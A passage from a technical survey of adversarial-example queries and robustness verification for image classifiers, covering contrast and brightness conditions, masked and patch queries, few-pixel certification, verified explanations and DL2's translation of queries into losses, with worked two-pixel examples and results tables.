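For colour images, Croce and Hein use a single unknown $\lambda_j$ per pixel and multiply each colour value by $1 + \lambda_j\sigma_{jc}$, where $c$ is the colour channel and $\lambda_j$ lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The three colour values of a pixel so rise or fall together, which mostly changes its brightness rather than its hue. The condition is still linear in $\lambda_j$ because the seed fixes everything else.

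The square root makes the limits looser than they may seem. At $\kappa = 0.8$, the setting for MNIST, a pixel whose surroundings vary by only 0.01 can change by 0.08, or about 20 levels out of 255, so only pixels in perfectly flat areas are sure to stay unchanged.

Croce and Hein also limited the number of pixels that could change. This limit isn't linear, because counting the changed pixels takes a yes-or-no variable for each pixel. They tested the combined conditions with a gradient-based attack on 500 test images from each collection. The table gives the accuracy after the attack, with the accuracy on unchanged test images in brackets.

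| Network's training | MNIST, up to 50 pixels | CIFAR-10, up to 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.2% (99.2%) | 27.6% (88.4%) |
| Against infinity-norm changes | 88.2% (98.5%) | 50.4% (79.9%) |
| Against locally scaled changes | 93.6% (99.3%) | 62.8% (76.2%) |

When pixels could take any colour, the corresponding attack cut the ordinary networks' accuracy to 3.6% on MNIST by changing at most 15 pixels, and to 7.0% on CIFAR-10 by changing at most 10. The local limits therefore made the attack much weaker, even though the limited attack could change several times as many pixels. It still found adversarial examples for about half of the MNIST images and most of the CIFAR-10 images.

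### One change for the whole image

The strictest kind of condition permits only a change that a camera or a lamp might make to the whole picture. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied two such conditions to a prototype classifier from Airbus. A brightness change adds one number $b$ to every pixel value. A contrast change multiplies every pixel's distance from a fixed grey level $\mu$ by one number $c$:

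$$x_j = a_j + b, \quad |b| \le \beta \qquad\qquad x_j = \mu + c\,(a_j - \mu), \quad |c - 1| \le \gamma.$$

Each query has one unknown instead of one per pixel. Both formulas are linear because the seed and $\mu$ are constants, and Elboher and colleagues encode them by adding an input layer to the network. They can combine separate changes to each pixel with a change in brightness but not in contrast, because $c$ would then multiply unknown pixel values.

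The same obstacle arises in queries about all images, which have no fixed seed. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) compares tools on such queries for MNIST networks. It reports results from the exact solver Marabou for brightness but not for contrast.

A combined change in brightness and contrast can be written linearly as long as the seed is fixed. *TSS* (2020) writes the change as $e^{\alpha_1}(a_j + \alpha_2)$, which isn't linear in $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Setting $p = e^{\alpha_1}$ and $q = e^{\alpha_1}\alpha_2$ gives $p\,a_j + q$, which is linear in $p$ and $q$. A limit $|\alpha_2| \le r$ becomes $|q| \le r\,p$, which is also linear.

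The Airbus classifier sorts 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. Elboher and colleagues used Marabou to test it on the images it classified correctly.

| Allowed change, 0-to-1 scale | Images | Counterexample found | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 24 | 1,073 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 139 | 958 |
| Contrast, factor 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,145 | 42 | 1,103 |
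| Contrast, factor 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,145 | 306 | 839 |
| Each pixel separately, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 829 | 14 |

They conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, and find this somewhat reassuring because outdoor lighting is hard to predict. Part of the difference is geometric. The last row allows a uniform brightening by 0.1, so it had to contain at least as many failures as the first. The second row is better evidence, because a brightness change of 0.5 goes far outside the smaller box and still fooled the classifier on only 139 images.

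The brightness formula also has no pixel-range constraint, so a white pixel at 1 can become 1.5. Adding the constraint directly would be too strict, because any nonzero brightness change pushes some values out of range in an image with both pure black and pure white pixels. A real camera clips the bright values, and the two-ReLU construction can represent this clipping.

### Distances meant to match human vision

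Recent attacks often replace these simple formulas with measures meant to track what people see. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, lists limits on how visible a change is and how much it alters the image's meaning, alongside the usual per-pixel limit. *DASH* (2025) describes attacks that confine the change to fine detail, and others that add a standard measure of colour difference to the loss. Coarse and fine detail can each be computed as weighted sums of pixel values, so limits on them can be linear, but the colour measure is not linear in the pixel values and is therefore poorly suited to most exact solvers.

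Another popular measure, LPIPS, compares how a trained neural network responds to two images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses it to compare adversarial changes within an infinity-norm radius of 8/255 with ordinary image edits. The adversarial images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 from their seeds. Cropping two pixels and resizing the image gave 0.074, and saving it again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. A minority of the adversarial changes were visible on close inspection, so the paper does not claim that they are invisible. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, per-pixel caps lowered LPIPS on ImageNet. The paper describes this only as less measured distortion, which doesn't show that people can't see the change.

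### What contrast conditions rule out

At radius 0.2 the two-pixel classifier has two separate groups of adversarial examples, each a small triangle in one corner of the box. One lies around (0.6, 0.7), where both pixels have become lighter. The other lies around (0.6, 0.3), where the first pixel has become lighter and the second darker. At (0.6, 0.3), class B scores $h_2 = 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$.

We now require the two pixels to differ by at most 0.2, which is the linear condition $-0.2 \le x_1 - x_2 \le 0.2$. Every image in the second triangle has a difference above 0.25, so the condition removes the whole triangle. In the first triangle the difference is always below 0.15, so that triangle is unchanged.

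| Added condition | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.7) | Query at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Satisfiable |
| Pixels differ by at most 0.2 | Excluded | Allowed | Satisfiable |
| Both pixels change by the same amount | Excluded | Allowed | Satisfiable |
| One contrast change around the grey level 0.45 | Excluded | Excluded | Unsatisfiable |

The image (0.6, 0.7) is the seed with 0.2 added to both pixels. Even the strictest limit on how the change varies between neighbours can't exclude it, because both pixels change by the same amount. Such a limit also leaves the threshold for this classifier the same, since uniformly brightening the seed by more than 0.175 is enough to change its classification. Only a smaller radius or a separate limit on overall brightness would exclude the image.

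In the last row, changing the contrast around 0.45 moves the two pixels by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their sum stays at 0.9 and the first pixel never becomes lighter than the second, so both ReLU units output zero and B's score stays at zero. The "unsatisfiable" result is correct, but it covers only a single line through the box, which contains two groups of adversarial examples elsewhere. Adding a condition can turn "satisfiable" into "unsatisfiable" but never the reverse, so a proof of robustness under a contrast condition means little unless the condition is stated with it.

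A contrast condition, like a small radius, doesn't guarantee that the changed image still shows what the seed shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes small changes that alter what an image shows without changing the classifier's label, and reports that training a network to resist ordinary adversarial examples made it more prone to this error. Contrast formulas use only pixel values, and the locally scaled ones allow the most change in busy regions, which can include the curved strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

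## Holding part of the image fixed

Contrast conditions link the changes at different pixels but still let every pixel change. A masked query is stricter. The search may change only the pixels in a chosen set, the mask, and every other pixel must equal the seed. Fischer and colleagues write it like this in DL2:

```
find i[shape]
where class(N(i)) = c,
      i[mask] in range,
      i[nm] = var[nm]
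init i = var
```

Here `var` is the seed, `range` is the full pixel range and `nm` is the mask containing every pixel outside `mask`. The last condition is a list of linear equations, one per fixed pixel, and a solver can replace each fixed pixel with a constant. If only a 5 × 5 square of an MNIST digit is free, 25 of the 784 unknowns remain.

Another of the paper's queries fixes the top of a handwritten nine and looks for an image on which two networks disagree:

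```
find i[28, 28]
where i in [0, 1],
      class(NN1(i)) = 8,
      class(NN2(i)) = 9,
      i[0:9,:] = nine[0:9,:]
```

The expression `0:9` covers rows 0 to 8, or 252 pixels. The other 532 pixels can take any value from 0 to 1. An image that satisfies the query might show an eight, a nine or a scribble under the top of a nine. If it shows a digit, at least one network is wrong, and nobody has to decide beforehand which one. Unlike an ordinary adversarial query, this one has no small radius to keep the true label the same.

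### What the free pixels may do

A query can combine a mask with different limits on the changes, and the choice of limit should depend on what the query is meant to represent. Here $M$ is the mask, $a$ is the seed and $x$ is the new image.

| Setting | Condition | Real situation |
|---|---|---|
| Small radius inside the mask | $\lvert x_j - a_j\rvert \le \varepsilon$ for $j$ in $M$, $x_j = a_j$ elsewhere | A faint local disturbance, such as a smear on the lens |
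| Full range inside the mask | $0 \le x_j \le 1$ for $j$ in $M$, $x_j = a_j$ elsewhere | A sticker, or an object that hides part of the scene |
| Limited number of changed pixels | At most $k$ pixels differ from the seed, in positions the solver chooses | Faulty sensor pixels, or an attacker who can alter only a few |

In the two-pixel classifier, class B's highest possible score differs between the first two settings. The seed is (0.4, 0.5), and B needs a score above 0.25 to win. With $x_1$ fixed and a radius of 0.2, $x_2$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Each ReLU unit outputs at most 0.1, the first at $x_2 = 0.7$ and the second at $x_2 = 0.3$. They are never positive together, so B scores at most 0.1. With $x_2$ fixed instead, both units output 0.1 at $x_1 = 0.6$, and B reaches 0.2.

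| Free pixels | Allowed values | Highest score of B | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | Within 0.2 of the seed | 0.1 | Unsatisfiable |
| $x_1$ | Within 0.2 of the seed | 0.2 | Unsatisfiable |
| Both | Within 0.2 of the seed | 0.3 | Satisfiable |
| $x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | Satisfiable |
| $x_1$ | 0 to 1 | 1 | Satisfiable |

At radius 0.2, both pixels have to be changed to change the label. Over the full range, changing either pixel alone is enough, so a limit of one changed pixel would not protect this classifier.

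### Patches and occlusions

In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a piece of tape that makes a classifier misclassify a "turn left" sign as "go straight". Black tape over white paint changes a pixel from 255 to 0, which is more than any small radius allows.

An attacker with a sticker can usually also choose where to put it. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) assumes an attacker who chooses the location and can give the pixels there any valid values. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses a similar model and describes the patch with a grid $P$ that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. If $y$ holds the attacker's pixel values, the new image is

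$$x = (1 - P) \odot a + P \odot y,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids position by position.

If the attacker can choose where to place a patch, checking robustness takes many queries instead of one. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that existing methods verify each position separately. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 photograph in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and a proof of robustness requires an "unsatisfiable" result for every position. The proof also covers patches of other shapes that fit inside the square, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

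Guo and colleagues instead treat the occlusion's position as an unknown. They add a small network in front of the classifier. This network takes the position, size and colour of the occlusion and produces the occluded image, so a solver for ReLU networks can search over positions and colours together. The position can fall between pixels, in which case the added network blends the old and new values. To speed up the search, they still divide the space of occlusions into smaller parts and check each separately.

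In a grey image, requiring the whole patch to have one colour leaves a single unknown colour value. Whether this makes the problem easy depends on the network. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies networks whose hidden neurons output only −1 or +1. For a patch of colour $c$ in a fixed position, each first-layer neuron receives $mc + q$, where $m$ and $q$ are constants, so its output switches at most once as $c$ increases, at $c = -q/m$. With 500 neurons in the first layer there are at most 500 switching points, and later layers can't add any because they receive only the first layer's −1s and +1s. Testing the switching points and one colour in each gap covers every possible colour in about a thousand model calls. Repeating this for every patch position still takes polynomial time.

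If each pixel in the patch can have its own value, the problem becomes NP-complete for the same networks. In the proof, the patch covers the whole image and each pixel represents a true-or-false variable, which is true when the pixel's value is at least 127.5. For ReLU networks, Guo and colleagues prove that even the single-colour problem is NP-complete. A ReLU outputs positive inputs unchanged, so later layers can create new switching points.

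### A few pixels anywhere

When the query limits only the number of changed pixels, the solver has to find the mask as well as the values. An MNIST digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and checking them all at a millisecond each would take 77 years. The allowed region also isn't convex. If two images each change five pixels, with none in common, the image halfway between them has ten changed pixels.

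An attack can avoid most of this work by picking a promising mask first. *Fooling Object Detectors* (Zhang, Wang and Ruan, 2020) describes an entry to a competition that allowed changes to at most 2% of the pixels, in at most ten connected regions, but did not limit the size of the changes. The attack measures how strongly the detector responds to each pixel and builds the mask from the pixels with the strongest response. It then smooths the mask by keeping only pixels that have at least half of their neighbours in the mask, and searches for values for the pixels that remain. If the search fails, other masks might still work.

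A proof has to cover all the masks, and the standard method is to check many at once. If no change to a set of 20 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any of the 15,504 sets of five among them can either. Earlier tools used lists of larger sets, chosen so that every set of five pixels in the image lies inside at least one. However, larger sets are harder to prove safe.

*FocusBranch* groups the cases more flexibly. Each group has a focus set $S$ and a level $l$. If at most $k$ pixels may change, the group contains the images with at most $k - l$ changed pixels outside $S$. For example, if $k = 4$, $S = \{1, 3, 7, 8\}$ and $l = 2$, at most two changed pixels can lie outside $S$. The group then includes an image that changes pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, but not one that changes 2, 4, 5 and 7, because 2, 4 and 5 are all outside $S$.

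To check a group, the tool computes a linear lower bound on the lead of the seed's label over each other class. It then sorts the pixels by their largest possible effect on the bound. The worst case consists of the $l$ most harmful pixels in $S$ plus the $k - l$ most harmful of all the remaining pixels. If the lead stays positive in that case, the whole group is safe. Otherwise the tool splits the group, as branch-and-bound methods do, by covering $S$ with smaller sets or by adding a pixel to $S$ and raising the level. Once $S$ has $k$ pixels and the level is $k$, no further split is possible, and an exact solver checks that one mask. Before the search, the tool samples groups at every level to estimate which starting level will be fastest.

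The paper tests 13 networks and leaves out images for which an attack had already found an adversarial example within the limit. The tools had 30 minutes per image, or an hour on the largest network.

| Changed pixels allowed | Images to prove | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by the best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

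The counts add up results from different networks, so most images appear several times. Images without a proof remain "unknown".

Some of the improvement comes from engineering, because FocusBranch can process many groups in parallel and the earlier tool can't. This probably explains much of the gain on convolutional networks (274 proofs against 196 at five pixels), where the tool seldom benefits from starting at a lower level. The gain on fully connected networks was larger (367 against 179). The evidence for colour photographs is thin, consisting of proofs for four of five images on one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of three pixels.

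### Which pixels are enough for the label

Masked queries can also help explain a classifier's decision. If no allowed change to the free pixels alters the label, the fixed pixels are enough to determine it within the given radius. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) looks for a small set of such fixed pixels and calls it an explanation.

Their procedure starts with every pixel fixed and goes through the pixels one at a time. For each one, a solver checks whether the label can change when this pixel and all the pixels already released are free within the radius. If the solver proves that the label can't change, the procedure releases the pixel permanently. If the solver finds an image with a different label, the pixel stays fixed as part of the explanation, and the procedure keeps the image as an example of the label change that fixing the pixel prevents. In the paper's nine-pixel illustration,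 the solver finds such images for pixels 4, 5 and 8. Those three form the explanation, and the other six can vary together within the radius without changing the label.

For the two-pixel classifier at radius 0.2, the result depends on the order in which the procedure tries the pixels. If it starts with $x_1$, it releases that pixel, because B reaches only 0.2. It then tries both pixels together, finds (0.6, 0.7), and returns $x_2$ as the explanation. If it starts with $x_2$, it returns $x_1$. Both answers are correct, since fixing either pixel keeps the label from changing, but a reader who saw only one answer might wrongly conclude that the other pixel doesn't matter.

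The result is minimal only in that no single pixel can be dropped from it. Going through the pixels in a different order may give a smaller explanation. Wu and colleagues therefore start with the pixels that affect the classifier's confidence least. On MNIST, with a radius of 5% of the pixel range, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. An explanation took nearly three minutes to compute.

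The solver must be right whenever it returns "unsatisfiable", but it may return "unknown". The procedure then keeps the pixel fixed, which is safe but can make the explanation larger than necessary. With a faster solver that returned "unknown" more often, the average explanation on MNIST grew to 331 pixels.

The radius matters just as much. For one handwritten zero, the label stayed the same even when every pixel could vary by up to 1%, so the explanation was empty. The radius also complicates the paper's comparison with Anchors, an older method without guarantees. Only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for MNIST passed 1,000 tests each, whereas VeriX gets 100%. But the tests overlaid the explanation on other images, which changes the input far more than the 5% that VeriX's guarantee covers.

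The main obstacle is the number of queries, at least one per pixel. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. It tries to free pixels in batches and halves a batch when the proof fails. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, build on this with FaVeX, which also starts with batches but switches to single pixels after the first failure on a single pixel, because large batches rarely succeed after that. FaVeX also reuses the way the solver split the previous query. When looking for an image with a different label, it starts from the most promising image of the previous search and varies only the newly freed pixel.

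The table shows the average time per image in seconds, with the same solver behind all three methods.

| Hidden neurons | Images | One pixel at a time | Halving batches | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 | MNIST | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

The explanations were nearly the same size with every method, so the only gain was in speed. On these small networks, most of the speedup came from the narrower search for images with a different label.

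Larger networks needed a change in the definition as well. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the solver ran out of time on every pixel it couldn't release. Explanations for three MNIST digits took almost four hours each and contained 452 pixels on average, and the solver never found an image with a changed label. De Palma and colleagues now leave a pixel free when the solver returns "unknown", and list it separately. Later queries have more free pixels, which makes a label change easier to find. The average time fell to 74 minutes. The explanations were about as large as before, but the solver now found an image with a different label for 207 of their 457 pixels.

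These images are weaker evidence than the ones VeriX collects, because they may also depend on changes to the "unknown" pixels. In the paper's nine-feature example, the eighth feature is provably harmless under the old definition but is part of the explanation under the new one.

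## Searching by turning the query into a loss

A condition on an image is either true or false, so it provides no useful gradient for an optimiser. DL2, the system by Fischer and colleagues, therefore translates each query into a loss that is zero when an image meets every condition and positive otherwise. The optimiser adjusts the pixels to reduce the loss, and an image whose loss reaches zero is an answer to the query.

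### The translation rules

A query consists of comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each comparison relates two terms, $t$ and $t'$, which can be pixel values, logits or any other quantities that are differentiable almost everywhere.

| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| $t \le t'$ | $\max(t - t',\, 0)$ |
| $t \ne t'$ | $\xi$ if $t$ and $t'$ are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $t = t'$ | $\lvert t - t' \rvert$ |
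| $t < t'$ | $\max(t - t',\, 0)$, plus $\xi$ if $t$ and $t'$ are equal |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $L(\varphi) + L(\psi)$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $L(\varphi) \cdot L(\psi)$ |

The positive constant $\xi$ is a penalty for exact ties. Fischer and colleagues set it to 1 and found that its value made little difference.

DL2 has no separate loss for "not". It moves each "not" inwards until it applies to a single comparison, and then replaces that comparison with its opposite. For example, "not ($\varphi$ and $\psi$)" becomes "(not $\varphi$) or (not $\psi$)", and "not ($t \le t'$)" becomes "$t' < t$".

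By the paper's first theorem, the loss is zero exactly when the conditions hold, because no loss is negative. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero only if at least one factor is. Without the cut-off at zero in the first rule, a condition met by some margin would have a negative loss, which could cancel out the positive loss from a violated condition.

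In the truck query, the label condition consists of nine comparisons. Apart from the tie penalty, its loss is

$$\sum_{k \ne 9} \max(z_k - z_9,\; 0).$$

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for deer, 2.1 for truck and 3.0 for horse, with every other class below 2.1. Only the horse term is positive, so the loss is 0.9. Deer adds nothing to the loss because its logit is already below truck's. Raising the truck logit or lowering the horse logit reduces the loss.

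Negating "the label is deer" gives the untargeted condition, an "or" of nine comparisons. Its loss is a product:

$$\prod_{k \ne 4} \max(z_4 - z_k,\; 0).$$

This product can be very large or very small. If the score for "deer" exceeds every other score by 5, the loss is about two million. If it exceeds them all by 0.1, the loss is a billionth, but the label is still "deer", so a program should check the conditions themselves before stopping, rather than rely on a small loss. With 1,000 classes, the product of 999 gaps of 5 is too large for standard floating-point arithmetic. A single comparison, $z_4 \le \max_{k \ne 4} z_k$, avoids the product and has the same solutions. Its loss is the gap between the score for "deer" and the highest other score.

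A loss also needs a useful gradient at images that don't yet meet the conditions. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with the condition that two variables both equal 1. An older translation, Probabilistic Soft Logic, turns this condition into $\max(x_0 + x_1 - 1,\, 0)$, which is flat wherever the variables sum to less than 1. An optimiser starting at (0.2, 0.2) therefore has a zero gradient and no direction to follow. DL2's loss is $|x_0 - 1| + |x_1 - 1|$. Its gradient at the same point is (−1, −1), so increasing either variable reduces the loss.

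### Bounds, per-pixel terms and restarts

DL2 minimises the loss with L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. Fischer and colleagues describe it as slower but more sophisticated than standard gradient descent. They can use it because a query's loss doesn't depend on a whole batch of training images.

The final B in L-BFGS-B stands for bounds. The version in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, accepts a minimum and maximum value for each variable. The manual page for modopt's *LBFGSB* states that the method supports no other type of constraint.

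DL2 therefore removes the pixel-range constraint from the loss and passes it to the optimiser as bounds. In the deer query, this takes out 6,144 comparisons and leaves 11: nine for the label and two for the distance limits.

DL2 next splits the upper distance limit into a separate condition for each pixel value, replacing $\|x - a\|_\infty < 25$ with $|x_j - a_j| < 25$. The gradient of an infinity norm gives a correction only for the pixel value that has changed most. After the split, the optimiser can correct every value over the limit at once, and Fischer and colleagues report that this makes such queries much faster to solve. The count of 11 terms applies only before the split, since the upper limit alone has 3,072 terms afterwards.

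The optimiser runs until the loss is zero or the time is up. If it hasn't found a solution after a certain time, DL2 restarts it from new values drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling method.

After the split, the distance limit only sets a minimum and maximum for each pixel value. L-BFGS-B could take these as bounds too, but the paper describes the limit as part of the loss when DL2 answers a query. DL2 removes the limit from the loss only in training, where it uses projection to return an image to the allowed region after each step.

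The paper's reason for removing the limit in training also applies to queries. The distance term and the label term can differ greatly in size, and the optimiser then tends to reduce mostly one of them. The balance also depends on the pixel scale. A value one level over the limit adds 1 to the loss on the 0-to-255 scale but only about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the label term stays the same.

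A later training framework, described in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025), does use bounds. It cuts the infinity-norm box down to the valid pixel range, stores the result as lower and upper bounds, and translates only the output condition into a loss. For the deer query, the loss would then contain only the nine label comparisons and the lower distance limit, which can't be a bound because it puts a hole in the box. The framework could also handle a masked query by setting both bounds of each fixed pixel to the seed's value.

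### What the 2019 evaluation found

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 with 18 query templates on five image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet. They filled in each template ten times per collection with different networks, classes and images, and ran each query for up to 120 seconds on a computer with one graphics card.

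For five of the templates, the table shows how many of the ten queries succeeded and how long the successful runs took on average. All five start from the seed and require any pixels that can change to have valid values.

| Further conditions | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label only | 10 (0.2 s) | 10 (0.2 s) | 10 (0.3 s) | 10 (0.5 s) | 10 (8.3 s) |
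| Wrong label, changes only inside a mask | 10 (1.4 s) | 10 (0.2 s) | 10 (0.3 s) | 9 (0.6 s) | 10 (11.8 s) |
| Wrong label, norm limit | 10 (6.4 s) | 10 (1.8 s) | 10 (6.6 s) | 9 (32.2 s) | 1 (12.0 s) |
| The same, with high confidence in the wrong label | 9 (1.7 s) | 10 (6.3 s) | 10 (5.6 s) | 9 (23.5 s) | 1 (12.2 s) |
| Norm limit, and only one of two networks is fooled | 10 (7.2 s) | 10 (2.3 s) | 10 (7.0 s) | 8 (39.6 s) | 0 |

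The hard ImageNet queries were the ones with a norm limit. The search solved 2 of 30 queries from the three templates that include the limit, and 119 of 120 from the other twelve search templates that ran on ImageNet. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values in these tests, so the limit adds that many terms to the loss. These extra terms could well explain the failures, but the evaluation didn't test this by passing the limit as bounds instead. The paper also doesn't list the distances it used, so some of the limits may have been too tight.

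The 10 out of 10 in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because without a norm limit nothing in the query keeps the image close to the seed. The search starts at the seed and may well end nearby, but the distance must be measured afterwards to tell whether the result counts as an adversarial example.

None of the 18 templates contains an "or". The paper tests one separately in a toy query that looks for a single number below $-c$ or above $c$. Between those values the loss is $c^2 - x^2$, which peaks at 0 with zero gradient, so a search that started exactly there would have no direction to follow. Every run succeeded, and those with $c$ up to 4,096 took less than a hundredth of a second. This is encouraging, but the toy query is much simpler than an untargeted image query, which has a nine-way "or".

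Another toy query involves no network and only requires a list of numbers to sum to between 1,000 and 1,001. Its running time stayed constant up to 8,192 variables, which is more than the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and then grew in proportion to the number of variables.

The number of conditions had a much larger effect. In the experiment with ordering conditions on the change to an image of a nine, Fischer and colleagues gradually increased the number of ordered rows and columns, allowing up to 300 seconds for each of the nine target digits.

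| Ordered rows, or rows and columns | Rows only | Rows and columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 9 (1.2 s) | 9 of 9 (1.9 s) |
| 10 | 9 of 9 (25 s) | 9 of 9 (89 s) |
| 20 | 9 of 9 (67 s) | 6 of 9 (213 s) |
| 28 | 9 of 9 (101 s) | 1 of 9 (271 s) |

The paper gives an average time of 270.83 seconds for all 28 columns without the rows. It gives the same average for all rows and columns together, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

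### The two-pixel classifier as a loss

In the two-pixel classifier, class B wins when $h_1 + h_2 > 0.25$. Apart from the tie penalty, the label loss is

$$\max(0.25 - h_1 - h_2,\; 0).$$

At radius 0.2, the bounds are 0.2 to 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.3 to 0.7 for $x_2$. How the search proceeds depends on where it starts.

| Start | Loss | Direction that lowers the loss | Where the search ends | Final loss |
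|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5), the seed | 0.25 | None | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.15 | (1, −1) | Just beyond (0.575, 0.325) | 0 |
| (0.55, 0.5) | 0.15 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.05 |

Both ReLU units output zero at the seed and still do after tiny changes to the pixels, so the loss doesn't change and its gradient is zero. A search that starts at the seed, as searches with DL2's adversarial templates do, stops immediately and has to restart from another point.

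At (0.5, 0.4), only the second unit is active, with an output of 0.1. Making the first pixel lighter and the second darker by the same amount $s$ raises this output to $0.1 + 2s$ and lowers the loss to $0.15 - 2s$. The two classes tie at $s = 0.075$, where DL2 adds its penalty of 1, but the loss is zero for slightly larger $s$. For example, the image (0.58, 0.32) gives B a score of 0.26 and lies 0.18 from the seed.

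The third start has the same loss as the second, but the search from it finds no adversarial example. Both units are active at (0.55, 0.5), and their sum is $2x_1 - 1$, in which the second pixel cancels out. The search can therefore only increase $x_1$, and it reaches the bound at 0.6 with B's score at 0.2. Reaching an adversarial example from there would take a fairly large change to $x_2$ in either direction, but small changes to $x_2$ don't change the loss.

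Putting the distance limit into the loss doesn't help this third search. Beyond $x_1 = 0.6$, the label term falls by 2 for every unit that the distance term rises, so the optimiser leaves the allowed box. It settles near (0.625, 0.5), where the label is about to change but the image is 0.025 too far from the seed.

With only two pixels, we can calculate how often restarts would work. The loss is flat over half of the box, as it is at the seed, and another sixteenth leads to the dead end at $x_1 = 0.6$. A search that takes small downhill steps succeeds from the remaining seven sixteenths, so ten random starts would all fail about 0.3% of the time. For a real image, nobody knows these proportions, so it is hard to say how many restarts are enough.

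### Objections to the translation

Researchers now call translations like the one in DL2 "differentiable logics" and mostly use them to train networks to obey rules. Their criticisms of these logics mainly concern training, and some matter less when the goal is to find a single image.

One objection is that any such translation is limited in what it can achieve. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) study scores that measure how well a learning controller's movements meet a specification. Higher scores are better, and a score of zero or more means success. The traditional rule scores an "and" by its worst part. If several parts tie for worst, improving only one of them leaves the total unchanged, so the score doesn't reflect the controller's partial progress. They call a rule shadow-lifting if improving any one of several equally scored parts improves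 the total.

They also want the rule to be idempotent, meaning that combining equal scores returns the same score. Ordinary "and" has this property, since "$\varphi$ and $\varphi$" means the same as "$\varphi$". It is also associative, meaning that it doesn't matter which parts are combined first. No scoring rule can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting. For example, parts that score 1, 1 and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small improvement, reduce to 1 and $1+\epsilon$ when the two 1s are combined first. Parts that score 1, $1+\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ reduce to the same pair. An associative, idempotent rule therefore gives both sets the same total, while a shadow-lifting rule would score the second set higher for its extra improvement.

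Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that a rule can't be idempotent, smooth and always correct about success. If one part scores exactly 0 and the other is positive, the total must be 0, because it has to change sign when the first part does. So when both parts score 0, raising either score alone leaves the total at 0. If the rule is smooth, raising both scores to a small $\epsilon$ must then change the total by much less than $\epsilon$, but an idempotent rule must turn two scores of $\epsilon$ into a total of $\epsilon$.

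DL2 gives up idempotence by defining "and" as a sum, so a condition written twice counts double. The sum is associative and reflects every improvement in a violated condition. Even without repetition, equivalent queries can give their conditions very different weights. If all 3,072 pixel values exceed the distance limit by 1, the single infinity-norm condition adds 1 to the loss, while separate conditions for each pixel value add 3,072. The two queries have the same solutions, but the optimiser takes a different path and may stop at a different point.

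Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compare seven of these logics with machine-checked proofs. They confirm that DL2's "and" is shadow-lifting and not idempotent. They list as another weakness that DL2 can't compute the loss of "not $\varphi$" from the loss of $\varphi$ and has to rewrite the formula first. This is only a minor inconvenience for image queries, because the rewriting always works. They suggest that DL2 may be ideal for specifications that avoid negation and don't need idempotence. They also found that the published proof of shadow-lifting for Varnai and Dimarogonas's scoring rule was incomplete, and supplied the missing parts.

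Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) give the harshest assessment of DL2, in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. They find that DL2 has shadow-lifting but lacks good algebraic properties, and that its gradients can vanish. The algebraic finding seems to contradict Affeldt and colleagues, who prove that DL2 fits a standard algebraic structure called a residuated lattice. The two results probably differ because Affeldt and colleagues first extended DL2 with connectives the original lacks, including an implication.

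The alternative that Flinkow and colleagues propose also gives up idempotence, but in a controlled way. Lower values are truer, as in a loss, and values can be negative. "And" and "or" become

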